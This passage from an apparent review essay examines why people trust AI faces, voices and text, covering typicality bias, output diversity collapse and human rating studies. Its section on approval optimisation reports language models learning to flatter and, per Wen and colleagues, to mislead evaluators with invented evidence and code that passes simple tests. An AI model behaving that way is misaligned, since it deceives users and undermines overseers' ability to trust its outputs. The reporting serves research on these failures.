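The formula shows how outputs can become concentrated. The ratio of two answers' probabilities equals their ratio under p₀ multiplied by exp(Δr/b), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged, but if the rewards differ by 0.1 and b is also 0.1, the ratio shifts by a factor of 2.7 in favour of the better-rated answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe b = 0.001 as common, and with that value the same difference multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. They conclude that the diversity of the optimum depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards, and much less on the direction of the KL penalty.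 Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, agree that switching direction does not solve the problem. In the mathematical training they studied, a forward KL penalty often moved probability to answers that earned no reward.

Actual training may depart from the formula by favouring whichever of two equally good answers is already more common. Sinha and colleagues analyse how probabilities change as a model learns to maximise reward. Suppose that answers A and B are equally good, C is bad, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both good answers beat the average reward by the same amount, but the model gives A more often, so A receives more reinforcement and pulls further ahead of B. This continues as long as the model sometimes gives bad answers. A strong penalty for drifting opposes the effect, and at the optimum above A and B would keep their original ratio, but with a weak penalty an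 accidental early lead can grow.

Preference training can make a model's outputs uniform without making them typical. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, support different actions. They trained separate copies of three language models towards each side. The copies came to favour the trained side almost every time, even where the original model had favoured the other. They also became worse at arguing for the opposite side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Linking preference training to typicality requires a further assumption about what raters like.

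### Typicality bias and Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, supply that assumption. They argue that human raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, partly because it is easy to process, and that reward models learn this typicality bias from them. They measure the typicality of an answer by its log probability under the base model (the language model before post-training) and write the reward as

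r(y) = r_true(y) + a log p₀(y)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and a is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives p\* ∝ p₀ exp(r_true/b) exp((a/b) log p₀). The last factor is p₀ raised to the power a/b, so

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + a/b) exp(r_true(y)/b)

Any positive bias makes the exponent greater than 1, which has the same effect on equally good answers as lowering the temperature. For example, if two equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Since 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.0041, the new probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08. The model now produces the more familiar joke about eleven times as often as the other.

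*Verbalized Sampling* estimates *a* using HelpSteer, a collection of answers with human ratings. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness, with *a* = 0.57 when the base model was Llama 3.1 and 0.65 when it was GLM 4.5. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

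This is good evidence that raters favour text to which language models assign high probability, but weaker evidence that bias is the reason. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more predictable. In a broader check with five base models and four sets of preference data, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. But GPT-4 was the judge in one of those sets, and its preferences may not have the same causes as people's.

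The estimate also cannot be put directly into the formula, because the researchers measured typicality as the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a bias of 0.57 on the average is a bias of only 0.57/200 on the total. The exponent is then about 1.03 with b = 0.1, which would hardly change the distribution, but about 3.9 with b = 0.001, which would still sharpen it considerably. Typicality bias could therefore matter a lot or very little for long answers, depending on how weakly developers penalise drift. Its effect should be clearest in short answers.

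Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. If post-training has pushed the model towards its single most probable answer, repeated requests for a joke about coffee will keep producing the same joke, but the most probable answer to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones. Zhang and colleagues hope that the stated probabilities will reflect the base model's original spread of answers. In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. People also rated the dissimilarity of pairs of jokes on a four-point scale, giving an average of 1.83 to pairs from ordinary requests and 3.01 to pairs from Verbalized Sampling.

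However, jokes from a plain request for a list scored 2.93, so asking for probabilities added little. Geng and colleagues found that plain lists often gave more variety than Verbalized Sampling and every other existing method they tried. They suggest this is because they tuned list length and asked for far more answers, up to 512 per prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. But *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) still treats Verbalized Sampling as the state of the art among prompting methods. Its own method, which restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training, worked well in combination with Verbalized Sampling.

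These remedies reveal little about the cause, because asking for a list would help against any process that had concentrated a model's single answers, whether or not human raters preferred the familiar. Evidence on the cause has to come from following a model through its training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released every intermediate version. The "Think" version lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning when it learned to imitate reasoning written by two other AI models, before any preference training. The "Instruct" version, which then learned from a wider range of sources, was 38% below the base model after its imitation stage and lost another 23 percentage points in preference training. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only by reinforcement kept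 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

Much of the loss in these models therefore came from imitating narrow examples. This is consistent with forward KL, because a model that faithfully covers a narrow set of examples will be narrow too. Typicality bias may still have played an indirect part, since human preferences may have shaped the two models that wrote the examples. It looks like one contributor among several, and researchers have yet to measure how much it contributes in a commercial chatbot.

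### Mode, mean and typical sample

Even where a model moves towards its most probable outputs, they need not be typical in the sense that matters for faces. The mode of a distribution is its most probable point, the mean is its average, and a typical sample is the kind that usually turns up. These nearly coincide for the heights of adult women but can be very different for images and text.

StyleGAN2 starts from 512 random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable single point, which is also the mean, has all 512 numbers equal to zero. But a sample's squared distance from that point is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is usually about √512 ≈ 22.6. Almost all samples lie between 21 and 24 units away, and practically none are close to the most probable point.

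A biased coin illustrates a similar effect in text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who tosses it should expect about 60. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that text chosen to maximise its probability under a language model was dull and repetitive, while human writing regularly contained words to which the model assigned low probability.

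The mean can be just as unrepresentative. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) and *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) both illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two clusters. If the clusters have variance 1 and lie at −3 and 3, minimising forward KL centres the curve at 0, where the data are 45 times sparser than at either peak. The model's most probable output is then one that hardly ever occurs. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one cluster and misses the other. Many early neural speech synthesisers had the first problem. They learned to predict the average of all the plausible ways to say a sentence, and they sounded muffled because no real recording is such an average.

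Faces are unusual because averaging them produces another plausible face, as composite photographs show. This is why truncation towards a mean code can produce convincing portraits, and why researchers can test whether people trust an average face. Essays can't be averaged in this way, and there is nothing halfway between "yes" and "no". A language model's outputs instead concentrate around certain probable answers, which people may not consider typical. For example, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world.

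Findings about averageness in faces may not apply to text, because the experiments on composites and morphs tested nearness to a mean, while typicality bias concerns high probability under a language model. An experiment has yet to show that readers trust more probable text more when its content is held constant. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of HelpSteer comes closest, but the raters judged how helpful the answers were, and someone can find an answer helpful without trusting its source more.

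### Approval optimisation

AI text could also win trust without being typical. Preference training makes high-reward answers more probable, including ones the base model would rarely give. Suppose the base model gives a frank answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, raters score the flattering one 0.5 higher, and b = 0.1. The reward multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵ ≈ 148, from 1:9 to about 16:1, so the trained model flatters 94% of the time. Here approval optimisation makes a rare answer dominant because people like it, whereas typicality bias would have made the most common answer even more common.

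Whether this makes people trust the model depends partly on how well the reward model predicts their judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature while changing little else. Three people compared each original answer with its rewrite, as did four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. The AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

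Reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time on vague and jargon-filled answers, mostly because the models favoured them and people did not. The models also favoured lists, but there their choices differed from people's only about 15% of the time. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, but the chatbots chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

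Part of the problem seems to start in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers had list formatting, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn a rule from a modest human preference, which may have had other causes. Across the rewritten answers, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples that penalised the features, disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

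Training on approval therefore often means training on a flawed prediction of approval, which complicates this explanation of why people trust AI text. A model trained with a reward model that gives jargon high scores may write answers that people trust less. Training on approval should increase trust mainly where the reward model's scores match people's preferences, as they roughly did for lists and, among the reward models, for flattery.

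A more worrying problem is that people sometimes approve of an answer because they haven't noticed it is wrong. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people only a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After preference training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained model became better at citing selective or invented evidence and at writing faulty code that passed simple tests.

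That result is less secure than it first looked. In 2025, critics who had reviewed the experiment's code argued on the forum LessWrong that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute the general argument that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people who cannot check its answers. OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem in April 2025 and withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that had limited flattery.

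Image generators, like text generators, can now be optimised for human approval. StyleGAN2 learned without human ratings, but Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on hundreds of thousands of human choices between pairs of pictures, and people preferred the results to the original model's. If people now trust a face from such a generator, it may be because the face is average, because guidance has exaggerated its smile, or because earlier users liked similar pictures.

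## Rating studies that compare AI material with human material

The simplest way to test whether people trust AI material more than human material is to mix the two and ask people to rate how trustworthy each item is. Faces from recent generators usually score modestly higher than real ones. Some synthetic voices also score higher than human voices, though this depends heavily on which human voices they are compared with. The results for text are mixed.

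### Faces

In an early comparison, *Trustworthiness Perception Is Disrupted in Artificial Faces*, Balas and Pacella (2017) found that people trusted artificial faces less than real ones, the opposite of what later studies found. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, attributed the 2017 result to the face generators of the time. The generators, the faces and the raters all changed between 2017 and the later studies, so the reversal alone can't show that people began to trust artificial faces because they could no longer spot them.

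Nightingale and Farid ran the experiment that prompted the hypothesis. They made 400 faces of varied age, sex and race with StyleGAN2, and used a neural network to find a similar-looking real face for each one in Flickr-Faces-HQ. They recruited 223 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw 128 of the 800 faces, one at a time and with no time limit, and rated them from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48.

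Nightingale and Farid describe the synthetic faces as 7.7% more trustworthy, but that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same 0.34-point difference would be nearly 10%. The standardised difference is a better guide, and it was moderate (d = 0.49). The preference was also widespread. The reported t-statistic of 14.6 implies that the mean gap between a rater's scores for the two kinds of face was about one standard deviation of those gaps (14.6/√223 ≈ 0.98). If the gaps follow a bell curve, about five in six raters gave the synthetic faces the higher average. The sex of the face made a larger difference than whether it was synthetic, with women's faces averaging 4.94 and men's 4.36, a difference of 0.58 points.

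The raters are very unlikely to have favoured the synthetic faces because they could tell which ones were synthetic. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid report that 315 other people who tried to tell real and synthetic faces apart were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, were right only 59% of the time.

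Matching the synthetic faces with similar real ones may have narrowed the trust gap. If StyleGAN2's faces are unusually average, the real faces that most resemble them will also be more average than a random selection from Flickr. Matching would then remove part of the difference that is supposed to make people trust the synthetic faces more.

In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026) reused the real and StyleGAN2 faces and added 400 from Adobe Firefly, a commercial diffusion model. Each participant rated 96 faces on the same seven-point scale. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives the averages as 4.03 for the real faces, 4.36 for the StyleGAN2 faces and 4.70 for the Firefly faces.

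The gap between StyleGAN2 and real faces was 0.33 points, almost the same as in 2022. The result was therefore replicated with new raters, although this doesn't show whether it would hold for new faces. The average for the real faces fell by 0.45 points, more than the gap itself. The raters were different people, and they may have judged each face partly against the others they saw, so a score of 4.03 means little outside its own experiment.

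McGuire and colleagues also asked 169 other people whether each of 96 faces was real. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, and they found the Firefly faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 faces. Yet people trusted the Firefly faces more, so something other than realism must have raised trust in them by enough to outweigh any trust lost because they looked less real. McGuire suggests that two different psychological mechanisms drive judgments of trustworthiness and realism.

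That may be right, but the averages don't show that the judgments are unrelated. Firefly's faces differ from StyleGAN2's in many ways, and among the faces from either generator, the more realistic ones may still be trusted more. People do sometimes connect the two judgments. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw only real photographs but confidently called many of them fake. Their impressions of how attractive and trustworthy the people looked strongly influenced those guesses.

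The Firefly result means that researchers can't use realism as a stand-in for trust. Evidence of hyperrealism, where people take AI faces for human more often than real ones, would not show that people also trust AI faces more. Better detection would not necessarily remove the trust either. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) gave 172 young adults some labelled examples and then showed them 20 Firefly faces and 20 real ones. The participants told the two apart better than chance, yet Firefly faces are the kind that McGuire and colleagues' raters had trusted most.

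The trust gap may be one sign of a broader preference for AI-generated images, as Oosterhof and Todorov's results would suggest. *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance* (Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues) found that people rated AI-generated images of orthodontic results as more attractive than images of real patients after treatment, and also preferred them when judging employability.

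The gap may also appear only when people see both kinds of face. That could be why Robbins and Grigoryeva found no extra trust in AI faces in their survey, where each person saw only one set of six. Six is a small number of faces, and the questions about loans and secrets may have made people more careful. But the survey resembles ordinary life in one way, since someone who gets a message from a stranger usually sees one portrait rather than 128 in a row.

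### Voices

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, predicted that listeners would trust AI voices less than human ones. They compared recordings of 40 young adults reading a sentence aloud with two kinds of voice made using software from the company ElevenLabs. The "generic" voices were new voices generated to match a requested sex, age and accent. The clones were copies of the 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of that person's speech. Fifty listeners in the UK heard the human and generic voices, and another 50 heard the human voices and the clones. Both groups rated how trustworthy and how dominant each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, and only afterwards learned that some of the voices were artificial.

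Contrary to the prediction, listeners rated the generic voices more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.5 to 6.8 points. Once the listeners knew that AI was involved, they rated the generic voices less real than the human ones (44.7 against 64.0) and called them human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the human voices. These results separate trust from realism more clearly than the face experiments do, because the same people made both judgments. However, they rated trust before they knew that AI was involved, and they might have trusted the generic voices less if they had been listening for signs of a machine.

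The generic voices also sounded far more dominant than the human voices, at 58.1 against 40.4. This fits poorly with the idea that people trust generated voices because they are close to average. If the software had only pulled human voices towards their average, its voices should have scored close to the human average for dominance, assuming that dominance ratings change roughly in proportion to pitch and other properties of the voice. People use voices of this kind to narrate advertisements, audiobooks and podcasts, and the voices may sound more like confident announcers than like the average person.

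The clones are a better test of the effect of synthesis itself, because each one copies a speaker who is also in the comparison. They scored 58.9 for trustworthiness and the human recordings 57.1, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Lavan and colleagues estimate the clones' advantage at 1.86 points, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 4.30, so the true difference could be a slight disadvantage or an advantage as large as the one they measured for generic voices.

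These results do not show that clones gain less trust than generic voices, even though only the generic voices had a significant advantage. The two estimates differ by about 2.3 points, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 3.6. To show that clones gain no extra trust, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, then test enough listeners and voices to rule out a larger one.

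Listeners' judgments of a voice also depend on which other voices they hear. Both groups heard the same 40 human recordings, but the group that also heard generic voices called them human 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the group that also heard clones. Average trust in the human recordings also differed between the groups by 3.3 points, nearly as much as the generic voices' advantage. Lavan and colleagues therefore played all three kinds of voice to another 50 listeners, but did not ask them about trust. These listeners called the human voices human 72% of the time, the clones 70% and the generic voices 39%.

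There was therefore no hyperrealism effect for voices overall, although a few individual clones sounded more real than the people they copied. The setting may make a difference. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* discusses mindfulness exercises with AI voices. Listeners were more likely to take these voices for human when they were not labelled as AI, and the paper suggests that a calm synthetic voice may seem more human in that context.

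In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025) compared synthetic voices with a varied set of human ones. They recorded a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups (White, Black and South Asian) saying three short sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open." Each person spoke once in a natural tone and once while trying to sound trustworthy, without examples to follow. Six ready-made voices from the text-to-speech service Narakeet spoke the same sentences. Then 180 listeners rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each speaker sounded trustworthy.

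The published comparisons imply that the synthetic voices scored about 0.9 points higher on average than people speaking in their natural tone, nearly three times the gap between synthetic and real faces in 2022. But when the same six people tried to sound trustworthy, their scores rose by about one point. Over all the speakers, the humans then led by about 0.05 points, which was not significant (p = 0.35). Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues summarize this as the synthetic voices scoring lower than the human ones, but that was true only of the White speakers.

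This non-significant result is more informative than the one for clones. The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.17 points, so any overall difference must be small for these voices. Extending that conclusion to other voices would be risky, because the interval accounts for chance differences between listeners but not for the choice of speakers. The White speakers who scored higher than the synthetic voices, for example, were only one man and one woman.

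One unusual speaker among six can also shift the results a good deal, whereas one unusual face among 400 hardly matters. The Black man averaged 2.7 seconds per sentence in his natural tone, while the corresponding Narakeet voice averaged 1.5. Listeners tended to trust slower speech less, and the researchers' exploratory model of the ratings suggests that the extra time would have lowered his rating by about 0.7 points.

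How people judge a cloned voice also depends on whether they know the speaker. For *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. The people who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the speaker.

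If clones did better only because they sounded cleaner, strangers and friends should both have favoured them, unless friends also marked them down for inaccuracy. Rosi and colleagues suggest that speech models make accents and speaking styles more uniform, which brings them closer to norms that people prefer. A stranger might hear this as an improvement, while a friend might hear it as a mistake. This explanation is the closest the voice studies come to supporting the typicality hypothesis, but Jaggy and colleagues found that people trusted typical human voices barely more than others. If Rosi and colleagues are right, the benefit may come from a favoured accent rather than from typicality in general.

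Strangers may also find cloned voices easier to understand. *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (Acoustical Society of America, 2026) describes research in which cloned voices were more intelligible than human speech in noisy surroundings. Being easier to understand might make a voice more trusted even if it was not typical, although the ratings above came from people listening to clear recordings.

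### Text

Text gives readers fewer clues about who produced it, so what they are told about its origin can strongly affect their ratings. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which people thought news headlines were less accurate when they carried an AI label, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Studies testing whether people trust AI text by default must therefore leave it unlabelled.

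Two studies from 2023 compared human and AI writing. Huschens and colleagues, in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found that readers considered the two about equally credible, but the AI text clearer and more engaging. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, in *AI Model GPT-3 (Dis)informs Us Better than Humans*, showed people true and false tweets on scientific and medical topics, some by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. People were more likely to believe a tweet if GPT-3 had written it, whether it was true or false. Clearer writing could explain this without any special trust in the source, and tweets by ordinary users are a low standard for comparison.

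Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that readers fall into a "fluency trap". Polished prose used to take education and effort, so it was some evidence that the writer was competent. Language models now let people produce it easily, but readers may still treat it as evidence. To test this, the researchers produced true and false summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. The false ones contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, and matched the true ones in length and tone. Each of 81 people read three summaries and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims were verified.

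When the summaries were unlabelled, readers rated the false ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78 (p = 0.43). Zhang, Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the false summaries deceived readers. But the p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from readers rating the false summaries 1.7 points higher to rating the true ones 0.7 points higher. These readers did not reliably favour the true summaries, but that doesn't establish that people in general are unable to tell the difference.

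The topics also differed. All the unlabelled true summaries that people read were about quantum computing, while the unlabelled false ones were about silk or matcha. Readers may have felt less sure about quantum computing. The same problem affects the ratings of summaries with the AI banner. True summaries averaged 6.70 with the banner and 5.78 without it, even though the researchers say that labels make people discount accurate text. But the labelled true summaries were about silk and matcha, so the topic may have caused this difference too.

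A more basic problem is that the experiment had no badly written or human-written summaries for comparison, so it could not test whether readers believed the false summaries because the prose was polished. Some participants said they had relied on how well the text read, which fits that explanation. But anyone who knows nothing about the history of silk will struggle to spot an invented dynasty, whether the summary is written well or badly, by a person or by an AI.

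### What else could produce the gaps

The experiments on faces and voices used scales of different lengths, so the table also gives each gap as a share of the scale's full range. A positive gap means the AI material scored higher.

| Study | AI material | Human material | Gap in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 faces | Matched photographs | 0.34 | 6% |
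| McGuire and colleagues | StyleGAN2 faces | Photographs | 0.33 | 6% |
| McGuire and colleagues | Firefly faces | Photographs | 0.67 | 11% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic voices | Young adults reading aloud | 4.1 | 4% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | The same young adults | 1.9 (not significant) | 2% |
| Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues | Narakeet voices | Natural tone | about 0.9 | 15% |
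| Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues | Narakeet voices | Trying to sound trustworthy | about −0.05 (not significant) | −1% |

The largest and smallest gaps involve the same synthetic voices and the same six people, and only the way those people spoke differed. Which human material makes a fair comparison depends on the question. If the question is whether a bank should replace its recorded announcements with synthetic ones, the fair comparison is a trained announcer. If the concern is telephone fraud, it is a practised fraudster, who will be trying to sound trustworthy. A person reading a sentence in a neutral tone is a weak comparison in both cases.

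A similar problem affects the Firefly faces. Adobe trained Firefly on openly licensed images and its own stock photographs, which photographers take to sell, while the real faces in the experiment came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Raters may have preferred the look of stock photography. Flattering training data can hardly explain the StyleGAN2 faces' advantage, but it might explain why the Firefly faces' advantage was twice as large.

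The effect of screening out faulty AI faces depends on how many the researchers discarded. Leger and colleagues' figures imply that the average trust ratings of different faces have a standard deviation of 0.55 points. If image quality correlates with trust at 0.5, discarding the worst tenth of the faces would raise the average by only about 0.05 points. Keeping just the best quarter would raise it by about 0.35 points, as much as the whole gap between StyleGAN2 and real faces.

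Lavan and colleagues also regenerated clips with audible faults. They defend screening by arguing that people who use AI material in the real world, including those who want to deceive, would screen it too. That is a good reason to use screened items when estimating the danger from fraudsters, but a poor one when testing whether people trust AI material by default, because a person has helped select the material.

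Facial expression is another possible cause, since people trust smiling faces more. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that 65.5% of the real faces in the 2022 experiment were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones. This difference should have favoured the real faces, and Nightingale and Farid concluded that expression could not explain the gap by itself. But counting smiles does not measure how broad or warm they are, and people also respond to resting faces that look slightly happy. Expression is a more open question for Firefly, since guidance can exaggerate whatever expression a prompt suggests. Ivory and Nightingale's later analysis of trust in all three sets of faces did not include happiness, which they acknowledge may account for some of the unexplained variation.

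Differences in sound quality could create or hide a gap between ratings of human and AI voices. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and long silences from all the human and AI clips. Removing noise may have made the human speakers more pleasant to listen to, but removing their breaths may have made them sound less natural, so it is hard to say whether the editing helped the human or the AI voices. In Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' study, the human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own computers and microphones, whereas the Narakeet voices came straight from the software. The researchers evened out the loudness, but that does not remove the sound of a room or a cheap microphone, so some of the synthetic voices' 0.9-point advantage may reflect listeners' preference for cleaner recordings.

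## Measurements of AI outputs: whether typicality explains the trust

Rating studies show that people trust recent AI faces a little more than real ones, but they don't explain why. If typicality is the reason, AI faces must be more average than real ones, people must trust more average faces more, and the two effects together must be large enough to produce the difference in trust. Researchers have measured each of these for faces, and AI faces are somewhat more average. This probably explains part of the extra trust in StyleGAN2's faces but little of the extra trust in Firefly's. For text, researchers have measured uniformity in detail but have not shown that it makes readers believe what they read.

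### Whether AI faces are more average

Miller and colleagues had people judge the averageness of Nightingale and Farid's 100 White StyleGAN2 faces and the 100 real White faces matched to them. In their second experiment, 610 White Americans each rated either the male or the female faces on one of 14 attributes, such as how much a face would stand out in a crowd. The raters did not know that some faces were artificial, and the researchers excluded anyone who guessed. On average, raters found the AI faces less distinctive, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real ones, as face-space theory predicts for faces near the centre.

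These ratings fit the hypothesis, but they also show that averageness is hard to isolate. People tend to trust familiar and attractive faces more, so any of these differences could raise trust.

Miller and colleagues mainly studied why AI faces look real. In their first experiment, 124 people judged whether each face was human. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the photographs. The researchers call this effect hyperrealism. People who mistook more AI faces for human tended to be more confident (r = 0.39). Nightingale and Farid's earlier data showed the same effect for White faces (69.5% against 52.2%) but not for other faces (50.5% against 51.3%). Miller and colleagues attribute this difference to the large share of White faces in StyleGAN2's training data.

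In Miller and colleagues' analysis of hyperrealism, people did not use averageness as a cue that a face was human. The statistical model allowed all 14 attributes to link a face's true origin to how often people called it human. Three attributes misled people, who took well-proportioned, familiar and unmemorable faces for human although the AI faces had more of these qualities. Proportions accounted for about 70% of the misleading effect, and averageness for almost none. Averageness could still matter, because average faces also tend to look familiar and well proportioned, and a model that includes all these attributes has to divide the effect among them.

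Measurements of face shape don't depend on raters' impressions. Boudníková and Kleisner (2024), in *AI-generated faces show lower morphological diversity than real faces do*, compared photographs of 197 Czech men with 200 AI-generated male faces, half from StyleGAN2 and half from the image generator DALL·E 2. All the faces had neutral expressions. The researchers marked 72 points on each face and removed differences in position, size and rotation. They then measured the variation in shape within each group as the average squared distance from the group's mean, which was 0.00396 for the real faces and 0.00289 for the AI faces. The AI faces were also more symmetrical.

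Boudníková and Kleisner conclude that the AI faces were more average, but the faces' low variety does not establish that. A group's average squared distance from any fixed point equals the group's variance plus the squared distance from its mean to that point. Boudníková and Kleisner also report that whether a face was real or artificial accounted for 10.1% of the variation in shape, which implies a squared distance of about 0.0015 between the average AI face and the average real one. Adding the AI faces' variance of about 0.0029 gives them an average squared distance of about 0.0044 from the average real face, compared with about 0.0040 for the real faces. If both published figures come from comparable coordinates, the AI faces varied less but were slightly further from the human average.

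The two generators also produced different average faces. Each generator's faces varied much less on their own (0.00143 for DALL·E 2 and 0.00173 for StyleGAN2) than the two sets did when pooled, which can only happen if the sets have different means. The figures imply that the two averages were about 0.07 apart, slightly more than the typical distance between a real face and the average real face (0.06). At least one generator's average must therefore have been far from the Czech average. The cause may be mundane, since the real men all came from one country and camera distance changes the apparent shape of a face. The researchers had also discarded AI faces that looked too old, too young or too emotional, which would have reduced the variety of the rest.

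In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) used neural networks trained to recognise people. Such a network turns each photograph into a set of numbers that can reflect skin and colouring as well as shape. Treated as coordinates, these numbers placed AI faces nearer the centre of face-space than real ones. This is better evidence of typicality than low variety is, because faces can resemble each other without being near the centre.

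Dunn and colleagues also tested 36 "super-recognisers" (people exceptionally good at recognising faces) and 89 motivated people without that ability. The super-recognisers were 7% better at telling AI faces from real ones. They were more likely to call a face artificial if it lay near the centre, while the other participants showed no such pattern. In ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, describes the most advanced AI faces as "unusually average – highly symmetrical, well-proportioned and statistically typical." So averageness can also arouse suspicion, at least in a few skilled people who know that some of the faces are fake. Most people seem not to treat it as a warning, so it could still lead them to trust a face.

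### Averageness and trust in the same faces

Ivory and Nightingale tested the hypothesis most directly by measuring the averageness of faces that people had already rated for trust. They used the 1,200 faces from McGuire and colleagues' experiment, 400 each from Flickr, StyleGAN2 and Firefly. Each set contained 50 men and 50 women from each of four racial groups (Black, East Asian, South Asian and White).

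Software located 478 landmarks on every face in three dimensions. After aligning the faces, Ivory and Nightingale averaged the landmarks of the real faces in each of the eight combinations of sex and race. They then measured how far each face, real or artificial, lay from the average for its group:

d = √(Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ|²)

Here xᵢ is the position of the face's i-th landmark, and mᵢ is that landmark's position on the average face. A smaller d means a more average face.

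The mean distance from the average was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.047 for Firefly faces. Both generators differed from real faces by a highly significant margin, but not significantly from each other (p = 0.585). StyleGAN2's faces were about 13% closer to the average than real ones and Firefly's about 11% closer, less than half the 30% in the earlier example of truncation. Matching real faces to synthetic ones may have narrowed the difference. The researchers also included each real face in the average they compared it with, which made the real faces look slightly more average than they were. Correcting for that would widen the gap by about a sixth.

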